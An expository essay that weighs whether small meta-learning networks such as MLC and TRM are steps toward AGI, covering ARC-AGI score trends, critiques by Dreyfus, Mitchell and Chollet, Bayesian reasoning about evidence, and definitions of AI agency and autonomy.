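The best ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from almost nothing to near the maximum in about 16 months.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, the best entry in ARC Prize's open contest | 24.0% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement program | 54% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
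| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

ARC Prize lists the 92.5%, while the 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table. The rows are not strictly comparable. NVARC faced a fully private set of puzzles and spent about $0.20 on each. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which could have leaked because the developers' systems have already received the puzzles. The refinement program, from the company Poetiq, had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly improve its answers, which raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Even with these differences, the improvement is very large. CHARM, the strongest of the small networks in the previous section, reached 46.7% on the public puzzles, which are easier to prepare for.

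In January 2026, before the scores above 90%, Chollet and colleagues argued that such results depend on "knowledge coverage". In their view, reasoning models can reliably automate a kind of task if their training data covers the field well and the task's answers can be checked. They think human reasoning is much less tied to prior knowledge. A benchmark can then overstate a model's generality even if the answers to its hidden puzzles never leak, because a model trained on plenty of public material can also do well on hidden puzzles that are similar enough to the public ones.

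ARC Prize's prompt to Gemini 3 Deep Think gave each grid as rows of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. But the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours the benchmark assigns to those numbers. The prompt could not have revealed this code, so the model must have learned it in training.

This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but much weaker evidence about how it solved the puzzles. The original public puzzles have been online since 2019, so a model trained on much of the internet would probably know their colours anyway. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle. Chollet and colleagues think the familiarity helps, but they cannot measure by how much or tell whether developers trained on ARC-AGI data deliberately. Replacing the numbers with arbitrary symbols and measuring how far the scores fall would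 give a better idea of how much it helps.

The broader argument doesn't depend on the colour code. Frontier models have the same kind of limit as MLC networks, but their range of practice is vastly wider, and for most purposes that difference matters more. The wide range can also make the limit harder to detect, because few tests fall outside it. Chollet and colleagues credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems that their knowledge doesn't directly cover. They also judged that high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 had become mostly a matter of engineering, which the following summer's scores bore out, but that matching human efficiency would take new ideas. They responded by preparing an interactive benchmark, ARC-AGI-3.

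There is little reason to credit small networks with the rise from 3.0% to 95.0%. Long reasoning came first, and no public evidence connects MLC or TRM to the models at the top of the table. Even in ARC Prize's contest, which limited computing power, the leading entry relied on synthetic data and on further training with each puzzle's examples. Chollet and colleagues trace that entry to a language-model system that had won the year before. The two small networks, TRM and CompressARC, won prizes for their papers instead.

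There is a stronger case that the ARC-AGI benchmark influenced large models. Four leading companies reported ARC-AGI scores when they released models in 2025, so they were clearly paying attention to it, and it may have influenced what they worked on. But the benchmark dates from 2019 and was not based on work with the small networks that later attempted it. SCAN did come out of research on small networks, and it helped make systematic generalisation a standard subject of testing, but its influence on frontier models is hard to establish.

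Small networks have contributed most to understanding what makes the ability learnable. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what a frontier model was trained on, so when it succeeds on a new combination, critics can always object that it had seen something equivalent. With a small network, researchers can control every training example. Lake and Baroni used this control to show that practice made the difference to an otherwise unchanged transformer, and Pruthi and colleagues used it to expose a kind of success that involved no combining.

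## What the arguments for and against a step establish

The same experiment can support opposite answers to the forum reader's question, depending on what else one assumes. Writing out each argument's premises and conclusion makes those assumptions easier to find.

### Removing an obstacle

The most direct argument for a step is this:

1. General intelligence requires systematic generalisation.
2. Neural networks did not have it.
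3. MLC gave it to a neural network.
4. Therefore MLC removed an obstacle to building AGI from neural networks.

The first premise is plausible on either definition of AGI. A system that had to learn "skip twice" separately from "skip" and "twice" would be a very inefficient learner and could hardly match people across most mental tasks. The second premise is roughly true on tests such as "add jump" for networks trained in the ordinary way.

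The argument uses "systematic generalisation" in two senses. General intelligence requires combining familiar parts in almost any subject. The network trained with MLC could combine words within one family of invented languages, but it failed when a rule was even slightly outside its training range. The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion, that MLC removed an obstacle to systematic generalisation within the range covered by training.

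Even the general ability would be only one of several requirements for general intelligence. SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, conversed with a user about simulated coloured blocks, which it could move. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) reproduces a conversation in which the user mentions a steeple and SHRDLU replies that it doesn't know the word. Once the user defines a steeple as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU can look for steeples in the scene, and it builds one on request. This is much like the child's "skip twice", yet SHRDLU was nowhere near general intelligence.

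A defender of MLC can reply that SHRDLU was systematic because Winograd wrote its rules, whereas Lake and Baroni's network learned to be systematic from examples. Learning might extend to subjects for which nobody can write the rules. This is the best reason to take the result seriously, but so far it has extended only where a designer supplied the right kind of practice.

### Refuting a claim of impossibility

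A second argument needs much less from the experiment:

1. Some people claimed that no neural network could generalise systematically without built-in symbolic machinery.
2. Lake and Baroni's network did so.
3. Therefore the claim is false.

The reasoning is valid because one counterexample refutes a claim about all networks, however small the network or artificial its training. The counterexample can even be the best of ten training runs.

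What the argument shows depends on what "systematically" means. If it means having no arbitrary gaps, the second premise is false, because the network's accuracy depended on irrelevant details such as the colour yellow. If it means usually being right about new combinations of a practised kind, the premise is true, but the argument refutes only the view that networks can't do even that. Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't hold that view, since they allowed that a network could implement a symbol system.

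Showing that AGI is possible does not show that it is near, because proof that networks can do one thing is very little evidence of how hard the remaining things are. The effect of such a proof also depends on what the reader already believed. Someone who was certain that networks could never combine words has a lot to reconsider, but someone who always expected them to learns almost nothing about AGI.

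### Success with few parameters

The puzzle-solving networks suggest a third argument, about size:

1. ARC-AGI puzzles test the ability to work out unfamiliar rules.
2. Some networks with very few parameters did well on them, even compared with much larger models.
3. Therefore scale is not the only route to this ability.
4. Therefore scale may not be the only route to AGI.

Chollet and colleagues call CompressARC's generalisation "remarkable" for such a compact network. But parameter counts don't include some of what made the scores possible, such as TRM's table of lists and CompressARC's built-in operations. With that qualification, the argument is sound as far as the third line.

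The fourth line doesn't follow from the third, because small specialised systems often beat large general ones. A pocket calculator multiplies more reliably than many language models do, but that isn't evidence that general intelligence might fit into a calculator.

A better version of the argument separates reasoning from knowledge. Chollet and colleagues list methods for doing this among the new ideas that AGI still needs. If reasoning can work without a large store of facts, a small network might do the reasoning and look the facts up elsewhere. ARC-AGI puzzles need almost no factual knowledge, so success on them fits this idea, but it can't confirm it, because in a task such as diagnosing an illness the reasoning depends on knowledge at every stage. The argument also doesn't show whether small or large models are the faster route to AGI, and large models have since scored far higher than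 small ones on these puzzles.

### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, objected to counting early successes as steps. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy" and the best-known illustration to his own brother, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, but no tree is tall enough, and space flight depends on something other than climbing.

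The argument can be set out as follows:

1. An early success is progress towards a distant goal only if extensions of the same methods can reach that goal.
2. Success in a restricted setting does not show that they can.
3. Therefore it does not show progress towards the goal.

Dreyfus applied this to Cog, a humanoid robot that Rodney Brooks and Daniel Dennett set out to build after Brooks had made simple insect-like robots. The project achieved none of its goals, but Dennett told Dreyfus that it had been making progress on all of them, though more slowly than expected. Dreyfus thought Dennett was assuming that human intelligence lies on a continuum with insect intelligence, which was the point in doubt.

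Dreyfus also had a specific reason to expect early methods to stop working. In the 1960s and early 1970s, AI programmers limited their programs to "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which the programmers had decided beforehand which few features could matter. Dreyfus thought the hard part in everyday life is knowing which facts matter, and programs limited to micro-worlds don't have to work that out.

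In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, Dreyfus (1998) described a boy called Jack who already has a kite and will make Janet take one back. Any four-year-old knows that the new kite goes back. One could give a computer the rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but the rule is false for marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions, such as someone who already has too many marbles.

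The language that Lake and Baroni gave to people and networks is a micro-world in this sense, because only the words and their order matter in it.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revived the argument for the era of deep learning. The first of the four fallacies she identifies behind overconfident predictions about AI is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She writes that when people see a machine do something amazing in one area, they often assume the field is that much closer to general AI. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which someone had called a step or a first step. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

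GPT-3 now looks like a bad example. OpenAI developed later models along the same general lines, and GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 on the ten-part test by Hendrycks and colleagues. If AGI is defined by breadth, GPT-3 was a step towards it, even if this approach never gets there. Current language models also have little trouble with questions like the one about Jack's kite, although nobody gave them a rule about presents.

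In *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, a Quanta Magazine interview from the same year, Mitchell doubted that more data would teach such systems to abstract, and said that none of the approaches she had discussed could deal with Chollet's puzzles. Frontier models have since come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-2. She could still object to how the models reached those scores, since she also said that anyone who has to train a system on thousands of examples has "already lost the battle". But that is an objection to inefficient learning, and it does not settle whether the same approach can lead to further progress.

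Dreyfus and Mitchell also drew on a long record of disappointment, and its value as evidence was already disputed in the 1970s. Reviewing a book by Dreyfus in The New York Review of Books, Bernard Williams agreed that small early successes had led to overconfidence but questioned how significant this was. A letter to the magazine replied that the boasting had not stopped, quoting the leading AI researcher Herbert Simon, who in June 1973 had credited the computer with "intuition and the ability to think for itself". This record is a good reason to distrust the next enthusiastic announcement, but it is weaker evidence about whether a new method works.

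GPT-3 offers limited support to MLC, because GPT-3 could already do many different tasks from written instructions. The GPT-3 case shows that some claims about first steps are true, but not which ones. The first-step argument is therefore best understood as a reason to require evidence that progress will continue beyond the first step. Assuming without evidence that progress will stop would be as much a mistake as assuming that it will continue.

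### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, has a different objection, which concerns what a high score means:

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.
2. Designers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task with training data or built-in knowledge, without making the system a more efficient learner.
3. Therefore skill at a known task does not measure intelligence.

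To support the second premise, Chollet describes a lookup table that answers each new case by copying the answer to the most similar stored case. With enough stored cases, the table could master any video game. Adding cases would raise its score but would not make it better at learning.

He sees the same pattern in OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. OpenAI called it "a step towards advanced AI systems". Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

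Chollet also explains why such results mislead people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are useful elsewhere. A machine may have no such abilities if its makers prepared it for chess alone. The same applies to Lake and Baroni's comparison, because the human participants, unlike the model, had not practised on thousands of similar languages.

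His alternative measure has four main ingredients:

- **Scope** is the range of tasks over which one measures the system. Chollet doesn't think a system can be intelligent without reference to some scope, and for human-like intelligence he would use tasks that matter to people.
- **Priors** are the relevant information about a task that the system has before it starts to learn.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that the system gains while learning. Repetition of something it has already absorbed does not count.
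- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far a good solution departs from the simplest rule that fits the training cases.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. Suppose that in the training cases −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are "true" and negative numbers are "false". If the test case is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", this rule fails. Copying the nearest training case's label would work, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Generalisation difficulty is zero when the simplest rule that fits the training cases also works on the test cases.

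To make these ideas exact, he measures information by the length of computer programs. H(A) is the length of the shortest program that produces A, and H(A | B) is the length of the shortest one that does so when B is available for free. Let S be the shortest adequate solution to a task, T the shortest program that does perfectly on the training cases, and M the system before it starts learning. Then:

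- Priors: P = [H(S) − H(S | M)] / H(S)
- Generalisation difficulty: GD = H(S | T, M) / H(S)

Experience, E, adds up how much each piece of training data reduces the part of the solution that the system still lacks, and divides the total by H(S). In simplified form, the intelligence of a system over a scope is

I = average over tasks of [value of the task × skill × GD / (P + E)]

The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that a system might go through.

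In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill at the same task. The first starts with 10% of the solution, gains another 30% from experience and has to bridge the remaining 60% by generalising, so its fraction is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The second starts with 70%, gains 10% from experience and has to bridge only 20%, so its fraction is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. They would score the same on a skill test, but the first is six times as intelligent on Chollet's measure. In practice nobody can calculate the exact values, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program, so the formula is mainly a guide to fair comparisons.

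By this measure, the 2023 network probably scores low. If the system being measured is the untrained transformer, the 100,000 practice languages count as experience, and if it is the trained network, what it learned from them counts as priors. Either way, the practice increases the sum of priors and experience (P + E), though by less than the figure of 100,000 suggests, because many episodes repeat the same lessons. The generalisation difficulty is low, since each new language follows a familiar template.

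The best reply to Chollet's argument is an exception he makes himself, for a "meta-task" that consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. MLC is a meta-task because the network has to learn a new language in every episode. His argument therefore applies less directly to MLC than to a chess program, and whether the exception covers MLC depends on how broad its range of tasks is. A single family of invented languages is clearly too narrow, but much more varied practice might qualify.

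The argument also depends heavily on its first premise. Chollet concedes that other definitions of intelligence may be valid and that his is not the "one true" definition. If AGI is defined by breadth of skills, it doesn't matter how efficiently a system acquired them, so a developer who gave a system enough skills would have built an AGI.

Chollet goes further and says that mastering a task with unlimited data or built-in knowledge brings general AI no closer. This doesn't follow from his premises, because the method behind a high score may turn out to be useful for much more than the original task, even if the score is poor evidence of intelligence.

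### Two precedents

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, and it became the basis of today's general language models. SHRDLU's success did not extend beyond small artificial worlds, although in its day it seemed much closer to general intelligence.

A user could ask the program SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put that block into the box. SHRDLU worked out which block the user meant, moved it and could later explain why it had done so. Wilks (1974), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, attributes SHRDLU's enormous impact to the limits of earlier systems. Few earlier AI programs could analyse a reasonably complex English sentence, and linguists' systems made no use of knowledge about the world. Even Sir James Lighthill, whose report to a British research council was harsh about most of AI,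 saw SHRDLU as one of the few hopeful signs.

Wilks admired the program, but he could already identify several limits:

- The definition of "pick up" was a procedure for moving the simulated arm. It would not help anyone understand a passenger who picked up some bags and ran for a train.
- "Block" meant a solid object, and the program probably had no way to handle a block that was an obstruction or a mental inhibition.
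- Conclusions in the blocks world followed by strict logic, whereas everyday understanding relies on rules that only tend to hold. If soldiers fire at some women and several fall, a reader assumes that the women fell, because people who are shot tend to fall.

Winograd had also stopped working on SHRDLU by then and had begun a new system on entirely different principles. He had openly chosen "a tiny bit of the world" so that he could give the program thorough knowledge of it. He had also warned that other people's programs may succeed because their designers picked problems with simple special-purpose solutions. *The problem with SHRDLU*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, adds that SHRDLU mixed language processing with planning, which made it hard to draw lessons for other systems.

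There were still reasons for optimism in 1974. Wilks noted that nobody had shown that the missing abilities could not be added. William Woods had built a system on essentially the same principles as SHRDLU that answered questions about lunar rock samples, so the approach did carry over to a second micro-world. *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* argues that optimism was reasonable at the time and that the approach's failure became obvious only when it broke down in more general settings.

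The most useful question at the time would have been how much human work the next task required, and answering it did not take hindsight. For SHRDLU, someone had to write procedures for new actions and supply the facts of every new subject. The transformer learned from examples, so a new task needed mainly new data. It could also process any sequence of symbols, not just text to be translated. Its inventors had already used it successfully to analyse the grammar of sentences, and they found that larger versions translated better.

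But these signs would not have been enough to predict the transformer's importance. Recurrent networks also learned from examples and worked on many tasks, yet the transformer largely replaced them in language models. It's also easy to find a pattern in two cases chosen because their outcomes are known. The signs are probably more reliable for ruling out methods that will lead nowhere than for identifying those that will succeed.

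MLC partly resembles both precedents. Like the transformer, it learns from examples, and researchers have extended it from invented words to grid puzzles. But for each new kind of task, someone has to write a program that generates suitable practice episodes, much as Winograd wrote procedures by hand. TRM's design also carried over to several kinds of puzzle, but unlike the transformer, it did not improve with size.

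### A cause of AGI or evidence about its date

Calling a result a step towards AGI can mean that it will help bring AGI about, or that it is evidence that AGI is closer than people had thought. A result can be a step in one sense but not the other. If developers eventually build AGI from transformers, the 2017 design will have been one of its causes, yet few people at the time had reason to change their forecasts because of a better translation system. A method that nobody adopts can still be evidence that AGI is closer. If MLC showed that a supposed barrier did not exist, people who had believed in the barrier should expect AGI sooner.

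Probability theory can say how much sooner. Suppose that before the result someone thought there was a 20% chance of a short path, meaning that AGI needs no further fundamental discovery. Suppose also that a result like MLC's had a 60% chance of appearing if the path is short and a 40% chance if it is long. The result is then 1.5 times likelier on a short path. These figures are only illustrative. In 100 imagined cases:

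1. The path is short in 20 cases, and the result appears in 12 of them.
2. The path is long in 80 cases, and the result appears in 32 of them.
3. The result therefore appears in 44 cases, and the path is short in 12 of those, or about 27%.

A quicker way is to use odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.375, and 0.375 / 1.375 is again about 27%. With the same starting point, other ratios give the following results:

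| How many times likelier the result is on a short path | Probability of a short path after the result |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 1.5 | 27.3% |
| 1.2 | 23.1% |
| 1.1 | 21.6% |
| 1 | 20.0% |

The change shrinks as the ratio approaches 1 and is zero at 1, because a result that is equally likely either way is no evidence.

For MLC, the ratio was probably close to 1. Lake and Baroni designed the practice to suit the test, so it had a good chance of working even if AGI was a long way off. An earlier version from 2019 had already had some success. Successes also attract more attention than failures, so the public would mostly have heard about successes whichever path leads to AGI. But the failures on SCAN had given people some reason to think that networks would need symbolic parts, so a ratio between 1 and 1.2 seems reasonable. That would raise a probability of 20% to at most 23%.

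The same calculation applies when the result fails to appear. In the example, this happens in 56 cases, and the path is short in only 8 of them, or 14%. Anyone who would raise their estimate of the chance that the path is short after a success should therefore be prepared to lower it after a failure.

People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Results from small networks are not independent, because many of them use similar designs, similar tests and each other's ideas. Treating three such results as independent, each with a ratio of 1.5, would wrongly raise an estimate of 20% to about 46%. The performance of frontier models is also much more direct evidence, so the 2023 result should hardly change an estimate made today.

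### What would make the step large

A small network's success would matter much more if the ability transferred to kinds of task it had never practised. For example, a network trained by MLC only on invented words might solve grid puzzles after seeing a few examples of each. Its designers could not have tailored the practice to the puzzles, so success would be far more likely if the network had learned something general. With a ratio of 4, the estimate in the example would rise from 20% to 50%.

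Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a milder test of transfer by Mitchell and Martha Lewis. They asked what "ijkl" should become if "abcd" becomes "abce", and both people and language models usually gave an answer ending in "m". When they changed the order of the alphabet, people still did well, but the GPT models they tested, which are now old, did worse. The design is still good because it keeps the rule and removes the familiar material. But a shuffled alphabet differs only slightly from the original task, and a large step towards general intelligence would require transfer to tasks that differ much more.

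Another important sign would be gains that persist with scale. Researchers could train networks of increasing size with and without MLC practice and compare them on new combinations. If the advantage disappeared in larger networks, MLC would be useful mainly as a substitute for size and varied data. Experiments by Redhardt and colleagues suggest this is a real possibility, since larger networks learned to combine parts without any special training method. If the advantage remained or grew, developers of frontier models would have a strong reason to use MLC.

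If developers used the method in general systems, it would become a cause of progress. The best evidence would come from training two otherwise identical frontier models, one with MLC episodes and one without, and finding that the first handled unpractised combinations better. Companies change many things between models, so without such a comparison nobody could tell how much of an improvement came from the method.

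## Why a learned skill is not agency

Even if a small network carried its skill over from invented words to grid puzzles, it would still only answer questions that someone gave it. Many people expect an AGI to take on a task, act, notice what happened and try something else, but whether it must do so depends on the definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) discusses that definition but bases its own on performance and generality, and grades autonomy separately. A system with a very broad set of skills but no autonomy could therefore be an AGI under the paper's definition, but not under OpenAI's.

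### What makes a system an agent

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions based on their effects, while autonomy is how much a system acts without human direction. A thermostat can run for years without anyone touching it, so it has some autonomy, but few people would call it an agent.

A definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains why a learned skill is not agency. Under this definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions began to affect the world differently. If an engineer altered a heater so that it cooled the room, a thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, whereas a person at the switch would soon stop.

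Their main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

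Suppose a mouse on ice is after some cheese, which is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse ends up on the side it heads for with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slides to the other side. Its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left, so it heads right. If q drops to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will head left once it has had enough trials to find this out. It should also head left if q stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25. A clockwork toy that always turned right would do as well as the mouse in the original set-up, so we can tell which of them is an agent only by making changes like these.

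Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doesn't rely on a single test. He describes agency as a profile with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: there are states that the system aims for in many situations and tries to maintain when something disturbs them.
- Autonomy: the system can start acting by itself and, at a higher level, relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in.
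- Efficacy: its behaviour affects the world without anyone else having to carry it out.
- Planning: it has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because they make a later goal possible.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, which Dung connects with having beliefs and being able to reflect on them.

Goal-directedness is the most basic part of agency. A robot that moved at random could run by itself and knock things over, but Dung would not count it as an agent. In his view, a system has a goal, in a minimal sense, if attributing the goal to it helps to predict or explain its behaviour. It can help to suppose that a chess program is trying to capture the queen, but it doesn't help to suppose that a pocket calculator is trying to get its sums right, because there is no state that the calculator keeps seeking out.

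Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, set a much higher standard. They deny that any current AI system has genuine agency, partly because such systems work within objectives that people have programmed. This standard would rule out agency in small networks, but it would also put a calculator in the same class as a system that can do a day's programming unaided. Under the less demanding accounts, the two can be distinguished.

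### Generality without autonomy, and autonomy without generality

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly on the physical world. Goal complexity is higher when a system has to divide its goal into subgoals and balance them against each other.

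| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A self-driving car gets through real traffic without a driver, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 could translate, give advice and write code, but only when someone typed a request. The car is therefore more autonomous and less general than the chatbot, and progress in either autonomy or generality does not necessarily bring progress in the other.

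The two scales overlap a little. Level 1 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale means automating a single task, and level 5 means performing all tasks without oversight, so a system needs some breadth to reach the top. Morris and colleagues' scale instead describes how a person and a machine work together. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, the scale runs from no AI at level 0, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent at level 5. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people still have to decide which level suits the circumstances.

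*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow capability closely. Its running example keeps the same model, tools and environment at every level and varies the user's role. For instance, a travel-booking agent could ask for approval before each payment or report its purchases afterwards, with the same skill at finding flights in both cases.

### Applying the criteria to the small networks

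The MLC network takes an instruction and some study examples and outputs a row of coloured circles. On Dung's first dimension, it's closest to the calculator. Anyone who knows the grammar and the network's usual mistakes can predict its answers, and assuming that it "wants" to be right improves the prediction very little. Dung does say that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to assume its goal is accurate text prediction, and one might say the same of a network trained to predict circles. But the MLC network doesn't maintain or restore any state of the world once it has answered. It can't choose its goal either, since the grammar of each episode fixes what counts as correct.

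The network has no autonomy in Dung's minimal sense, because it runs only when someone supplies a query. It did learn its skill from data, but Dung counts such learning towards a high level of autonomy only in systems that can already start acting by themselves. The network also lacks efficacy, because it has no environment to act on and its answer to one query has no effect on the next.

The network produces its circles one at a time, but its training did not require planning. Training compared every circle with a target, so the network never had to produce one because of what it would make possible later. It also keeps no memory between episodes, so no plan could last beyond a single answer. As for intentionality, nothing suggests that the network can represent its reasons as reasons, let alone reflect on them.

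Kenton and colleagues' test is harder to apply. If "dax" means red in one episode and green in the next, the network changes its answers in response to the different study examples, which looks like adapting to a world that works differently. But if the experimenters left the examples alone and began to count reversed answers as correct, the network would answer as before, because it receives no information about how its answers are scored.

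The training process, however, would adapt. Lake and Baroni in effect demonstrated this when they included human mistakes in the target answers and the resulting network made such mistakes too. Kenton and colleagues make a similar distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

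TRM is a more interesting case because it revises its own drafts. If someone introduced errors into a half-finished Sudoku solution, TRM might well bring it back towards the right answer. That resembles minimal goal-directedness. It also fits another researcher's description, which Kenton and colleagues quote, of an optimising system as one that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations".

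A marble in a bowl also fits that description. It ends up at the bottom wherever one drops it, but it wouldn't take another route if the bowl were upside down. TRM's draft is part of its own computation, and revising it neither changes the puzzle nor brings in new information. TRM also starts only when it receives a grid, stops after a fixed number of rounds and discards its working memory. If the rule of a puzzle changed, someone would have to retrain TRM. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, both small networks would probably get 1 for generality and 0 for efficacy.

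### How a tool becomes part of an agent

This lack of agency does not have to be permanent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern starts from a distinction by Holden Karnofsky, who proposed that future AI could consist of tools. Tools and agents both calculate which action would do best on some measure, but a tool shows the result to a user, while an agent carries the action out. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driving to someone else. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers can leave out the step of acting, but Gwern thinks they will have strong reasons to include it.

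His economic reason is that people are slow. Suppose that human checking takes up half the time of some process. If the machine's half becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s)

If a person still does half of a task, a machine that does the other half 10 times faster speeds up the whole task by a factor of 1.82. If the machine is 100 times faster, the factor is 1.98, and it can never reach 2. The better the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Customers also tend to want results. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to be at the destination. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but he expects the pressure to remove people to remain.

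He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can decide which data to collect, how long to compute and what to look up, all of which help it learn. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by not acting, so it should never do worse than a tool if it has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

The economic argument is the more convincing of the two, and events have largely supported it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that Salesforce, a software company, alone aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025. The argument about intelligence is harder to accept as it stands, because large language models acquired much of their ability by predicting fixed text, without acting on anything. Gwern also uses "action" so broadly that it includes attention, which every transformer uses. The MLC network would therefore already count as slightly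 agent-like, and the word would no longer distinguish it from a system that can book a flight.

In practice, developers turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop:

1. A program gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes down the next action, such as searching for a file.
3. The program carries out the action.
4. It adds the result to the record and returns to the first step, until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit.

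The loop supplies a goal, a way to act, a memory and feedback. Feedback matters most for Kenton and colleagues' test. Even if the model's weights stay frozen, it can choose a different command when the record shows that an earlier one did something unexpected. So a model that fails the test by itself can pass it as part of a larger system.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that their own ratings can change when developers add tools, memory or reasoning to a model. Their table puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools one level above ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and at the same level for generality. The underlying models also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

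The model itself must interpret what the tools return, choose useful actions, recognise its mistakes and stick to the goal over many steps. If the MLC network's colours were connected to a robot's movements, so that "dax fep" made it take three steps forward, the network's answers would affect the world. But if a wheel got stuck, there would be no way to tell the network, because its input can contain only eight words, six colours and some punctuation. It could translate commands inside an agent that did its planning elsewhere, just as TRM could find a robot's way through a maze.

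A small network's skill can therefore become part of an agent, but the same is true of a calculator's ability to do arithmetic. The incentives Gwern describes are also much weaker here, because they apply to systems that can take over valuable work, and hardly anyone would pay to automate the interpretation of an invented language.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example grids of earlier versions with small interactive environments. Chollet and colleagues announced this in January 2026 as the first major change since 2019. They designed ARC-AGI-3 to require exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition, their term for working out what one is supposed to achieve.

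In an invented example, a player sees a grid with a small blue square, some coloured tiles and a red frame in one corner, but no instructions.

1. The player presses each key to see what it does, and the square moves. This is exploration.
2. Stepping on a black tile sends the square back to the start, and the player has to remember to avoid it.
3. The square turns red on a red tile, which suggests that it should enter the red frame. The player has now found a likely goal.
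4. The player plans a route that passes over the red tile, avoids the black one and ends at the frame.

The environment tests for something close to agency as Kenton and colleagues define it, since the player has to discover how actions influence this world and behave accordingly. TRM could not attempt it, because TRM learns a puzzle's rule from pairs of grids and the environment provides none. Chollet and colleagues also planned the scoring to compare how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions, so a low score can reflect wasted moves as well as failure.

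According to ARC Prize, people can solve all the environments in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The best frontier model scored 0.37% when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026. ARC Prize revised the figures in its *ARC-AGI-3* paper in April, and Claude Opus 4.6 then had the best score, 0.50%. In July, ARC Prize reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two scores for the model, of 62.7% and 99.9%.

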